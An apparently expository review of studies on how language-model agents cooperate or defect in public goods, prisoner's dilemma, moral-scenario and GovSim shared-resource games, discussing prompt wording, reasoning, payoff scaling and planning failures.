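In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked one player in each of 150 games which plan earns more on average: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent of the time. When asked in rounds one and five of games with 10 percent risk, these three models answered 97 percent of the time that contributing nothing earns more. Yet the same players contributed 20.1 units on average in those games, compared with 20.3 at 90 percent risk.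 Neither Qwen3-235B's answers nor its contributions varied with risk. It answered in all 90 cases that contributing nothing earns more, even at 90 percent risk, but still contributed 18 units.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap in the battle of the sexes, so a model's correct answer about a game is weak evidence of how it will play.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, though. The question states both outcomes, while a player has to imagine them, and it doesn't cover what happens if only one player stops paying. A cautious player could know which plan earns more on average and still prefer the safe one. The prompt for each move also asked only for the decision, and the Qwen3 and Grok versions used do not reason before answering, so these models may never have compared the two outcomes while playing.

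### Scripted partners, mixed groups and selection

Next, each model joined five players that followed one of two scripts. In one, the five never contribute, so the target is out of reach, and in the other they contribute 4 units every round, so the pool reaches the target without the model's help. Contributing nothing is the best reply to both scripts, but no model did so in any of 500 games. Some early contributions are reasonable, because the models did not know their partners were scripted.

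Contributions are harder to justify once the outcome can no longer change. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped contributing at that point, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing, wasting 8 to 16 units per game. Arithmetic errors may explain part of this waste, since the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

Most of these models reacted to their partners. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 8.5 units alongside players who never contributed, 20 alongside players who contributed their fair share, and 4.5 alongside players who always contributed the maximum. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5 percent, including its interaction with partner type. Risk would explain half of the variation for a player who always made the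 best reply. These games could therefore be used to predict fairly well how GPT-5.6 Luna treats a free-rider, but they offer little basis for predicting how it responds to different levels of risk.

A model that always succeeds with copies of itself can fail when grouped with other models. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, because nearly all of them contributed exactly 2 units per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and the Gemini players had left no margin for the shortfall. Five Claude Haiku 4.5 players with one Qwen3-235B succeeded in all 30 games, because the Claude players tended to contribute slightly more than their share. One Grok 4.20 player with five Qwen3-235B players reached the target in 25 of 30 games because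 Grok 4.20 contributed more than its share, although this excess was wasted in self-play.

Within any one group, whoever contributes less earns more. Huynh and colleagues used the measured earnings to simulate agents copying models that earn more than they do. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen3-235B became the most common model. At 90 percent risk, groups drawn from the resulting mix reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when each group's model was picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite became the most common model at moderate and high risk. A company that keeps the agents that earn the most within each team could therefore make its teams less cooperative.

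All of these results come from five models and one game, played in English, with ten games per condition.

### Reasoning before choosing

If a model falls back on a default choice when it answers immediately, letting it reason first should make its choices follow the stated payoffs more closely. Two 2025 studies found this pattern in several models that are now generations old.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in which four players could each give all or nothing to a pot that was then doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it broke the decision into 15 steps before choosing, it contributed in only 33 percent of trials. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the paper's five-step example, the last step includes ensuring self-interest. The steps may therefore have given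 the model a selfish goal as well as more opportunity to calculate.

Li and Shirado also compared models that reason before answering with similar ones that do not. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
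| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The Claude comparison probably isolates the effect of reasoning best, because it compares the same model with and without extended thinking, whereas o1 and GPT-4o also differ in training. Cooperation changed least in this comparison, except for DeepSeek-V3 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model almost never cooperated even without reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably lead to defection.

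Defection also does not always mean that a model maximizes its own payoff. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either game. But when it was a bystander who could pay to penalize someone for treating another player unfairly, it paid in all 100 trials, although it had nothing to gain.

In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. Both models adjusted to their partners, with o1 cooperating more over time and GPT-4o less.

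*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Players then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pot. With a multiplier of 1.6 and all seven players in one group, a player got back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. The prompt explained the payoffs but, like the usual prompt in Huynh and colleagues' study, set no goal.

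Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. In 69 percent of its decisions, o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer, which none of the four models without built-in reasoning ever did. The explanations o1-mini wrote often mentioned free-riding or equilibrium play. It ended up with fewer tokens per round than Llama, 39.8 against 46.8, because the other players were copies of o1-mini that reasoned the same way and also contributed little.

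Some of the other results fit the paper's title less well. With low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens round after round, which looks more like a default than a calculated choice. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run with large swings.

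Llama's cooperation may also be partly due to a mistake. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote an explanation, generated by Llama, that contributing everything will maximize the project's earnings and therefore Llama's own payoff. This is wrong, because the direct return to Llama from contributing a token is less than the value of keeping it. The explanation also includes a sound reason, which is that a large contribution might earn rewards from others. A more capable model might contribute less simply because it doesn't make the error.

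DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens on average in this game and never free-rode, but it cooperated in only 3 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Those were single-round games without rewards or punishments, so a selfish player might behave differently in the two settings. Whether or not that explains the difference, neither result would have predicted the other well.

### A habit triggered by words

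*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) examines the internals of older open models for the source of such habits. When asked only for an action in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2 percent of rounds. The larger models still cooperated at least 89 percent of the time when the prompt described the game neutrally and rescaled the payoffs. But when "Circle" and "Square" replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models' cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent, and Llama-3-8B's rose to 72 percent.

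The researchers also generated 48 random two-player games with these neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas, in which the three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 percent of rounds. Their perfect cooperation in the original game had depended on that game's wording.

The logit lens is a technique for estimating which answer a language model would give if it stopped processing after a particular layer. In Llama-3-8B, the estimates favored defecting through the first 24 of 32 layers. The estimated probability of cooperating then jumped to 95 percent near the end before falling to 39 percent at the last layer. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late jump but ended at 82 percent. In Llama-3-8B, the late jump disappeared with neutral labels.

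To test cause and effect, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos altered Llama-3-8B. They isolated one component of the numbers that the model passes between layers and set it to 20 different values just before the model answered. The probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 percent. They did not try this in the larger models. When they derived the component again from new prompts, they got an almost unrelated one that had little effect, so it is uncertain what the original represents.

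The effect carried over only partly to other games. Strengthening the same component had increased cooperation in the earlier game, but in the stag hunt it made Llama-3-8B more likely to choose hare instead of cooperating on the stag. In the battle of the sexes, the component had an effect only at strengths that garbled the model's text, and in matching pennies it gave no reliable control. The component therefore doesn't work as a general setting for cooperativeness.

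Both the choice of partner and step-by-step reasoning could override the habit of cooperating. The larger models soon defected when they played Llama-3-8B, even with the original labels. When asked to reason step by step in self-play, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost never, and the two Qwen models' average cooperation fell to at most about 22 and 15 percent. This supports the view that reasoning weakens a default, because the model and the game stayed the same. But the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so the models may have followed that statement rather than worked out the equilibrium themselves.

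### Matching people on average

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes with people in a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally did not contribute less in a final round announced in the prompt. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response associated with a type of game instead of working out a response to the specific game.

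Steady contributions alone are weak evidence of a fixed habit. When Teo told the largest model what the others gave on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, about as much as people do. Identical players who respond to one another this way can settle at a stable level of contributions without following a fixed habit. The lack of a reaction to the last round is better evidence of a fixed habit.

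Language models can closely match average human cooperation and still behave differently from people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open models. Each of the 625 players had four neighbors on a grid and made one choice per round that applied to all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and players earned 0 in all other cases. The prompts used "green" and "brown" for the two choices to hide which game was being played.

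Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people. But individual people varied much more than individual Llama 4 players. People's cooperation rates averaged 36.8 percent with a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 29.1 percent and 7 points for the Llama 4 players.

People and Llama 4 players also followed different rules when choosing. After cooperating, their likelihood of cooperating again differed by an average of 39 percentage points when they had the same share of cooperating neighbors. Replacing a fifth of the Llama 4 players with ones that chose at random reduced this gap to 25 points, so noise accounts for only part of it.

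These differences matter when the setting changes. In a second network, some players had two neighbors and others had as many as 16. When the neighbors changed every round instead of staying fixed, people's average cooperation fell from 40.5 to 32.2 percent, while Llama 4's rose from 31.4 to 36.1 percent. Someone who used Llama 4 to forecast the effect of changing neighbors in this network would have gotten the direction wrong. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues caution that their human data come from one experiment and that they tested a limited range of prompts.

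## How wording and stakes change play when the payoffs stay the same

Neutral option labels alone sharply reduced cooperation in the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested. A real task with the same incentives as the game changes far more of the text than two labels, since it gives the players jobs, a relationship and something to lose. If a model's choices depend on such details, its cooperation rate in a matrix game will poorly predict its cooperation even in a task with identical payoffs.

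### The same games among friends and rivals

Lorè and Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four one-round games in five settings in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023). The players were heads of state at a summit, chief executives in a meeting, companies discussing a joint environmental commitment, colleagues competing for a promotion, or friends looking for a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and setting 300 times.

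Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In *snowdrift*, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the *prisoner's delight*, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

When the game was described as being between friends, GPT-4 always cooperated in all four games. In the other settings, it mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. A player who checked only whether mutual cooperation scores more than defecting alone would play the same way. Llama 2 distinguished more finely between the games than GPT-4 did in most settings, but the setting also affected it more. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting always lowers a player's own score.

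Lorè and Heydari estimated how much each game (a set of payoffs) and each setting (the story around the game) helped to predict a model's choices. Settings mattered more for GPT-3.5, and games mattered more for GPT-4 and, by a smaller margin, for Llama 2. But on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the scores for all games and settings add up to 0.88 for GPT-4, 0.46 for Llama 2 and only 0.05 for GPT-3.5, so neither had much influence on GPT-3.5.

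The friends setting may also have changed more than the wording. When asked to explain its choice there, GPT-4 wrote that the ultimate goal was to benefit the friendship, but in the business setting it wrote about maximizing profit. If the settings gave the players different aims, they changed the payoffs in the game theorist's sense, which covers everything a player wants, even though the points stayed the same. Cooperating more with a friend would then be a sensible reading of the prompt.

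### One persona in three formats

A change in behavior is harder to defend when only the layout of the prompt changes. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the prompt at a time in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt gave the model the persona of a strategic participant who maximizes long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. They wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

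A longer study by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the full results. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, it cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0 percent with the list. The table shows the change in self-play cooperation in percentage points.

| Model | From prose to list | From prose to table |
|---|---|---|
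| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The three versions differ slightly in content. The prose persona mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence about adjusting strategy, while the list and the table make "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. This difference could explain Gemini's results, because the list and the table lowered its cooperation equally, but it can't explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose.

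The effect also depended on the partner. Against four simple programs, switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 32, in both cases less than half the change in self-play. The change was probably larger in self-play because two players who react to each other can turn one early defection into many. DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation changed more against the programs (10 points) than against itself (1 point), so testing it only in self-play would have suggested that the list made almost no difference.

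Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Describing the options as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, but had little or no reliable effect on the other models. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated at most 80.7 percent of the time with the standard instructions, even though this experiment also used the prose persona. Some other difference between the two experiments apparently lowered its cooperation by at least 17 points. Changing the format of the record of earlier rounds shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no reliable effect on the other models.

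Ye and colleagues simulated a social network in which 100 agents could post, repost, reply or do nothing. When they rewrote the agents' profiles from a list to prose, GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action in 99.7 percent of decisions, but it addressed agents with a different opinion more often, by about 5 percentage points. In richer settings, a model could therefore take the same number of cooperative actions while changing whom it deals with.

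### Multiplying every payoff

Researchers can raise the stakes of a game without changing its structure by multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, λ. If defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, the new payoffs are 5λ and 3λ, and defecting still earns more. Every other comparison between two options also keeps its direction, including comparisons of average payoffs, so the Nash equilibria do not change. In a game with an uncertain end, the chance of another round that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation is the same too, because λ cancels:

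(5λ − 3λ)/(5λ − λ) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had language models play ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. Two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 6 each, and a lone defector got 0 while the partner got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

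*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 1,800 games played by the same three models in five languages. All three cooperated less at the smallest stakes than at the other two levels. Claude's cooperation rose by about 25 points as the stakes increased, while Mistral's barely changed. The researchers also trained a program to recognize four standard strategies in the records of play. It classified about 39 percent of players as always defecting at the smallest stakes and 18 percent at the largest.

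They contrast this with an evolutionary model in which always defecting takes over as stakes rise, reaching about 97 percent at the largest. They attribute the difference partly to training that rewards helpful behavior and partly to human habits in the training text. But the evolutionary prediction comes from how players in that model copy one another. A player switches to the strategy of someone who earns *d* more, before scaling, with probability

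1/(1 + e^(−βλ*d*)),

where β sets how strongly earnings influence copying. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues set β to 0.1. If *d* is 4, the probability rises from 51 percent at λ = 0.1 to 98 percent at λ = 10. Higher stakes make players copy success more reliably, but defecting is no better a choice for any one player than before. A player who only minimized penalties would ignore λ, so a shift in either direction is a departure from that standard.

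The models may have been reacting to how the numbers looked. Multiplying by 0.1 turns penalties of 2 and 6 into 0.2 and 0.6, and behavior changed most clearly between these decimals and the original whole numbers. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the smallest penalties in Vietnamese and tried to maximize them. If the numbers were points to win, the table would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options reversed. Each player would earn 6 if both chose the option that the researchers count as defection, and only 2 if both chose the other, so a cooperative model that misread the prompt would look like a defector.

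In 30-round games with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, three small open models also cooperated more once the stakes rose from their lowest levels. Cooperation was generally highest at multipliers of 1 and 10, and sometimes fell at 100 and 1,000. The language of the prompt mattered about as much as the stakes. Across all stakes, always defecting made up 34 percent of the strategies the program recognized when the prompts were in Arabic and 10 percent when they were in Vietnamese.

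### When one option is morally wrong

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, built MoralSim, which gives cooperation a moral meaning. In one scenario, two rival AI companies choose whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it wins 75 percent of new users, but if both do, they both lose customers in a scandal. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma and don't include the harm to users. The other scenarios involve partners who have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, and rivals who can make a cleaning product with a cheaper but polluting process.

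Each scenario was presented as both a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, alongside a neutral version. The partner was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the configurations, a player whose payoff fell below a threshold was eliminated. The prompts did not specify a goal. The table shows the average cooperation rate, counting partial contributions in the public goods game as partial cooperation.

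| Model | Neutral version | Moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when defecting was morally wrong, by 8 to 48 points. The neutral rates would therefore have predicted the level of cooperation in the moral scenarios poorly, but they would have predicted the models' ranking well, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. The order changed near the top, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more than GPT-4o in the neutral version and less in the moral scenarios. Both versions use the same two games and the same programmed partners, so this is a much easier test than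 predicting cooperation in open-ended work.

Backmann and colleagues conclude that no model consistently behaved morally. But their measure counts every defection as immoral, including defection against a partner who always defects. A model that only copied its partner would score about 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched its partner's previous move more often than any other model, scored 55.8 percent.

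All models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when low earnings could eliminate them. For most models, cooperation was highest in the contract scenario and lowest in the privacy scenario. In the contract scenario, the players are partners and the victim is the other player. In the privacy scenario, the players are competitors and the victims are outsiders. Either difference could explain the gap in cooperation.

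Rewording a scenario without changing its story made little difference. Three paraphrases changed the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 1.8 points. This is reassuring given the 75-point drop in GPT-5.2's cooperation, but the test covered only two models and two of the 32 configurations.

### Stakes that carry over from one round to the next

A larger payoff in a prompt still has no real consequence for the model. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) tried to give payoffs lasting consequences within the game. They adapted GovSim, a shared-resource simulation, and ran 540 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. The agents played in groups of four, and each could request up to 36 units from a common stock in each of eight periods.

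For a third of the agents, the prompt described what their requests would yield, but nothing carried over to the next period. Another third started with a reserve of 50 units. Their requests added to it, an operating cost of 20 units reduced it every period, and any agent whose reserve reached zero was permanently eliminated. The remaining third read only the basic scenario.

To finish all eight periods, an agent with a reserve had to request more than 13.75 units per period on average, because 50 + 8 × 13.75 − 8 × 20 = 0. Many requested too little, and by the end 22 percent of the Claude agents with reserves, 25 percent of the Llama agents and 32 percent of the Nova agents were insolvent.

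In the last period, Claude agents without reserves requested 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, and Llama agents requested 9.2 more. With reserves, the increases were 6.0 for Claude and 0.6 for Llama, and the Llama increase could be chance. Any stock left after the last period was of no use to anyone, though Downes and colleagues call the jump in requests exploitation.

They also acknowledge that their simulation contained no real dilemma. Every agent received whatever it requested, even when the stock was too low to cover it. The stock refilled to at least 30 units each time, so it could never collapse. One agent's requests had no effect on another's outcome, so nobody could free-ride and the insolvent agents' restraint benefited no one.

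The agents had been told about a shared stock, so some restraint was reasonable. But even if the stock had been a real limit, they did not need to go insolvent. Under the published refill rule, four agents could each have requested 14 units every period and survived without emptying it. Their insolvency looks more like poor planning than a necessary sacrifice for the group.

Downes and colleagues interpret the results in light of what language models are. They argue that a model learns to predict text, and a predictor gains or loses nothing from the events it predicts. Cooperation is only a problem for parties whose interests can conflict. Text also usually records what people did and what followed, but not what they would have earned by acting differently. They conclude that a language model can describe cooperation fluently and follow a cooperative script without having anything at stake.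 They also list five rival views and what to expect under each.

| Rival view | Expectation |
|---|---|
| All agents draw on one typical persona | Varied personas produce some free-riders |
| Assistant training made the models too cooperative | Models without that training defect more |
| The simulated environment was inadequate | A better environment produces realistic behavior |
| Stating payoffs in a prompt is enough | Stated and binding payoffs lead to the same behavior |
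| Only the group's overall behavior matters | Differences between individuals can be ignored |

The experiment is most relevant to whether stated payoffs are enough to predict play. After the games, the researchers asked surviving agents how much they would request if the others took different amounts. When the others took little, Llama agents with reserves planned to request 12.1 units less than those without, and Nova agents 8.8 less. Claude's plans did not change. However, the reserve also came with a running balance and a clear survival target, so the agents may have been solving a new arithmetic problem. A control group with the same balance but no penalty for reaching zero would help test this explanation.

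Downes and colleagues argue against the view that assistant training is to blame, citing evidence from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos that Llama-3-8B's cooperative tendency is stronger before that training. That evidence covers one model and one game. The experiment did not vary personas, and the authors accept that it can't separate their account from the inadequate-environment view.

The argument matters less for forecasting than for understanding human societies. A model can negotiate for a company without having interests of its own, as long as it tends to pursue the company's. In the game by Huynh, Pham and colleagues, a stated selfish goal was enough to change how several models contributed.

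### What a cooperation rate from one prompt can support

Running the same prompt more often makes its cooperation rate more precise, but doesn't show how much the rate depends on the prompt. Suppose a researcher tests *k* wordings with *n* runs each. If rates vary between wordings with standard deviation *w*, and between runs of the same wording with standard deviation *r*, the standard error of the overall average is

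√(*w*²/*k* + *r*²/(*kn*)).

If a researcher tests only one wording, *k* is 1, and adding runs cannot bring the error below *w*. GPT-5.2's rates with the three persona formats were 98.2, 23.0 and 97.0 percent, which gives a *w* of about 43 points. Three formats are too few for a good estimate, but a researcher would clearly learn more about GPT-5.2 from 30 runs in each of three formats than from 90 runs in one.

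Testing a model with one prompt can show that it is capable of a certain behavior, such as going insolvent while resources remain available. It can also show how the model reacts when a researcher changes only the partner or one incentive, although that reaction may depend on the wording. The MoralSim results suggest that large differences between models can persist when the story changes, so a single prompt may give a rough ranking of models. To forecast how often a model will cooperate at work, a company would need to test several versions of the instructions it plans to give the model.

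## The GovSim experiments on sharing a resource that can run out

A group playing a shared-resource game can fail through poor planning even if every member wants to cooperate. The best-known shared-resource game for language models is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Players choose among many possible amounts to take, instead of between two moves, and talk to each other between rounds.

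### One month in the simulation

Five copies of the same model play fishermen who share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps.

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
2. The program publishes each agent's catch.
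3. The agents discuss whatever they like. They can propose limits or complain, but unlike the players in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, they cannot pay to punish anyone.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons.

The simulation runs for at most 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. The prompt gives each fisherman the goal of earning as much as possible over many months and does not mention a last month.

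If *h* is the stock at the start of a month and *H* is the total catch, the next month starts with

min(2(*h* − *H*), 100).

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainable harvest as the largest catch that leaves next month's stock at least as large as this month's. That requires 2(*h* − *H*) ≥ *h*, or *H* ≤ *h*/2. A full lake therefore supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the fish run out in the third month:

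| Month | Stock at start | Total catch | Left over | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The agents end up with 32 tons each on average, when they could have had 120 each by taking 10 a month for the full year.

One agent can still gain by overfishing a little. Suppose it takes 11 tons while the other four take 10 each. The next month starts with 98 tons, and the group has to limit its catch to 48 for the lake to refill. If all five share the 2-ton cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. Over the two months, the overfisher gains 0.6 tons, each of the others loses 0.4, and the group loses one ton in total.

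Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce beside a river that their factories pollute.

### Survival in 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with five runs per scenario. Only five models ever lasted all 12 months, and the table shows how often.

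| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Most of the other models used up the whole resource in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk.

Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture, but it used up the river in the first month of every pollution run. GPT-4-turbo always preserved the lake but never the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the pasture requires relating sheep to grass. Neither the level of cooperation nor the ranking of models was consistent across the three descriptions of the same game, although with only five runs per scenario, much of the variation could be due to chance.

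Survival also doesn't measure how well a group uses the resource. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both preserved the lake in every run, but GPT-4o's agents caught 71 tons each over the year, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

### Later models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. The retested models passed or failed as they had in the original study. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run and caught almost the maximum, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. Japanese prompts made little difference to survival.

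Newer models played a modified fishery in Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Each of the five agents needs 7 tons per round to survive and can save any surplus. An agent that falls short and has no savings drops out permanently. A full lake still supports 50 tons a round, well above the 35 the group needs. The table covers five runs per model.

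| Model | Lasted 12 rounds | Lasted with nobody starving | Rounds with an unsustainable total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

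Several of these models do much better than most of the 2024 ones, but the minimum of 7 tons may have helped by suggesting a safe amount to catch. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups caught exactly 70 percent of the sustainable maximum in every run, the amount five agents would catch if each took 7 tons.

Mistral Large 3's groups never took more than the lake could replace, yet on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end. A company that looked only at the state of the resource would rate this model as highly as GPT-5.4 Mini.

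### Three causes of overharvesting

An agent may take too much because it wants more for itself, because it ignores how the resource regrows, or because the group has not agreed on a limit. These causes lead to different forecasts for other settings, such as sharing a computing budget that refills every night. A selfish agent may take too much of that budget as well, while an agent that ignores regrowth could share it without trouble because there is no regrowth to work out. If the problem was the lack of an agreed limit, a supervisor who sets one might solve it.

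A researcher has to check that the agents could have preserved the resource before blaming them for losing it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a planner's calculation to check this. In one of Rehm's harder versions, the lake shrinks until it supports only 28 tons a round. Five agents then can't all survive without savings, however well they cooperate.

### Ignoring regrowth

Piatti and colleagues gave each model four kinds of reasoning problems about the simulation, 150 of each. Scores on each kind explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. The strongest link was with the test in which a model chose a catch on its own, which is unsurprising because that task is almost the same as the first harvest.

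Some models could calculate a sustainable harvest but did not keep to it. Llama-3-70B always gave the right answer when asked for the largest equal catch that would preserve the fish, yet it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude 3 Opus always answered the equivalent question about the river correctly but still used up the river immediately.

In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues tested universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Survival time rose by four months on average. Llama-3-70B went from never surviving to always surviving in the fishery and pollution scenarios, though it still failed in the pasture.

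The added line included the sustainable amount, so moral reasoning may not have caused any of the improvement. Many agents do seem to have been willing to hold back once they knew the limit. Testing a prompt that included the moral question but not the number would help separate the two effects.

GPT-4o-mini's failure in the reproduction also looks more like poor foresight than greed. Each copy took exactly 20 tons, a fifth of the lake's fish, which is a fair way to divide a fixed stock but leaves no fish to reproduce. With the extra line, the copies took the sustainable maximum all year.

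Curvo and colleagues also kept the mathematical structure of the fishery but replaced it with a shared house where trash builds up and housemates must spend effort removing it. Eight of the 11 models kept the house livable for 12 months in every run, while only three had preserved the lake. The researchers suggest that the models may be more careful to avoid losses than to secure gains, and note that the housemates sometimes discussed taking turns. A simpler possible explanation is that some models tend to name large amounts, which would empty a lake but keep a house clean without any planning ahead.

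### Selfish aims

Each agent's goal in the usual GovSim prompt is to maximize its own long-term income. A selfish agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to preserve the lake, as long as it expects the others to do so. If it expects them to empty the lake this month, its best reply is to take as much as it can.

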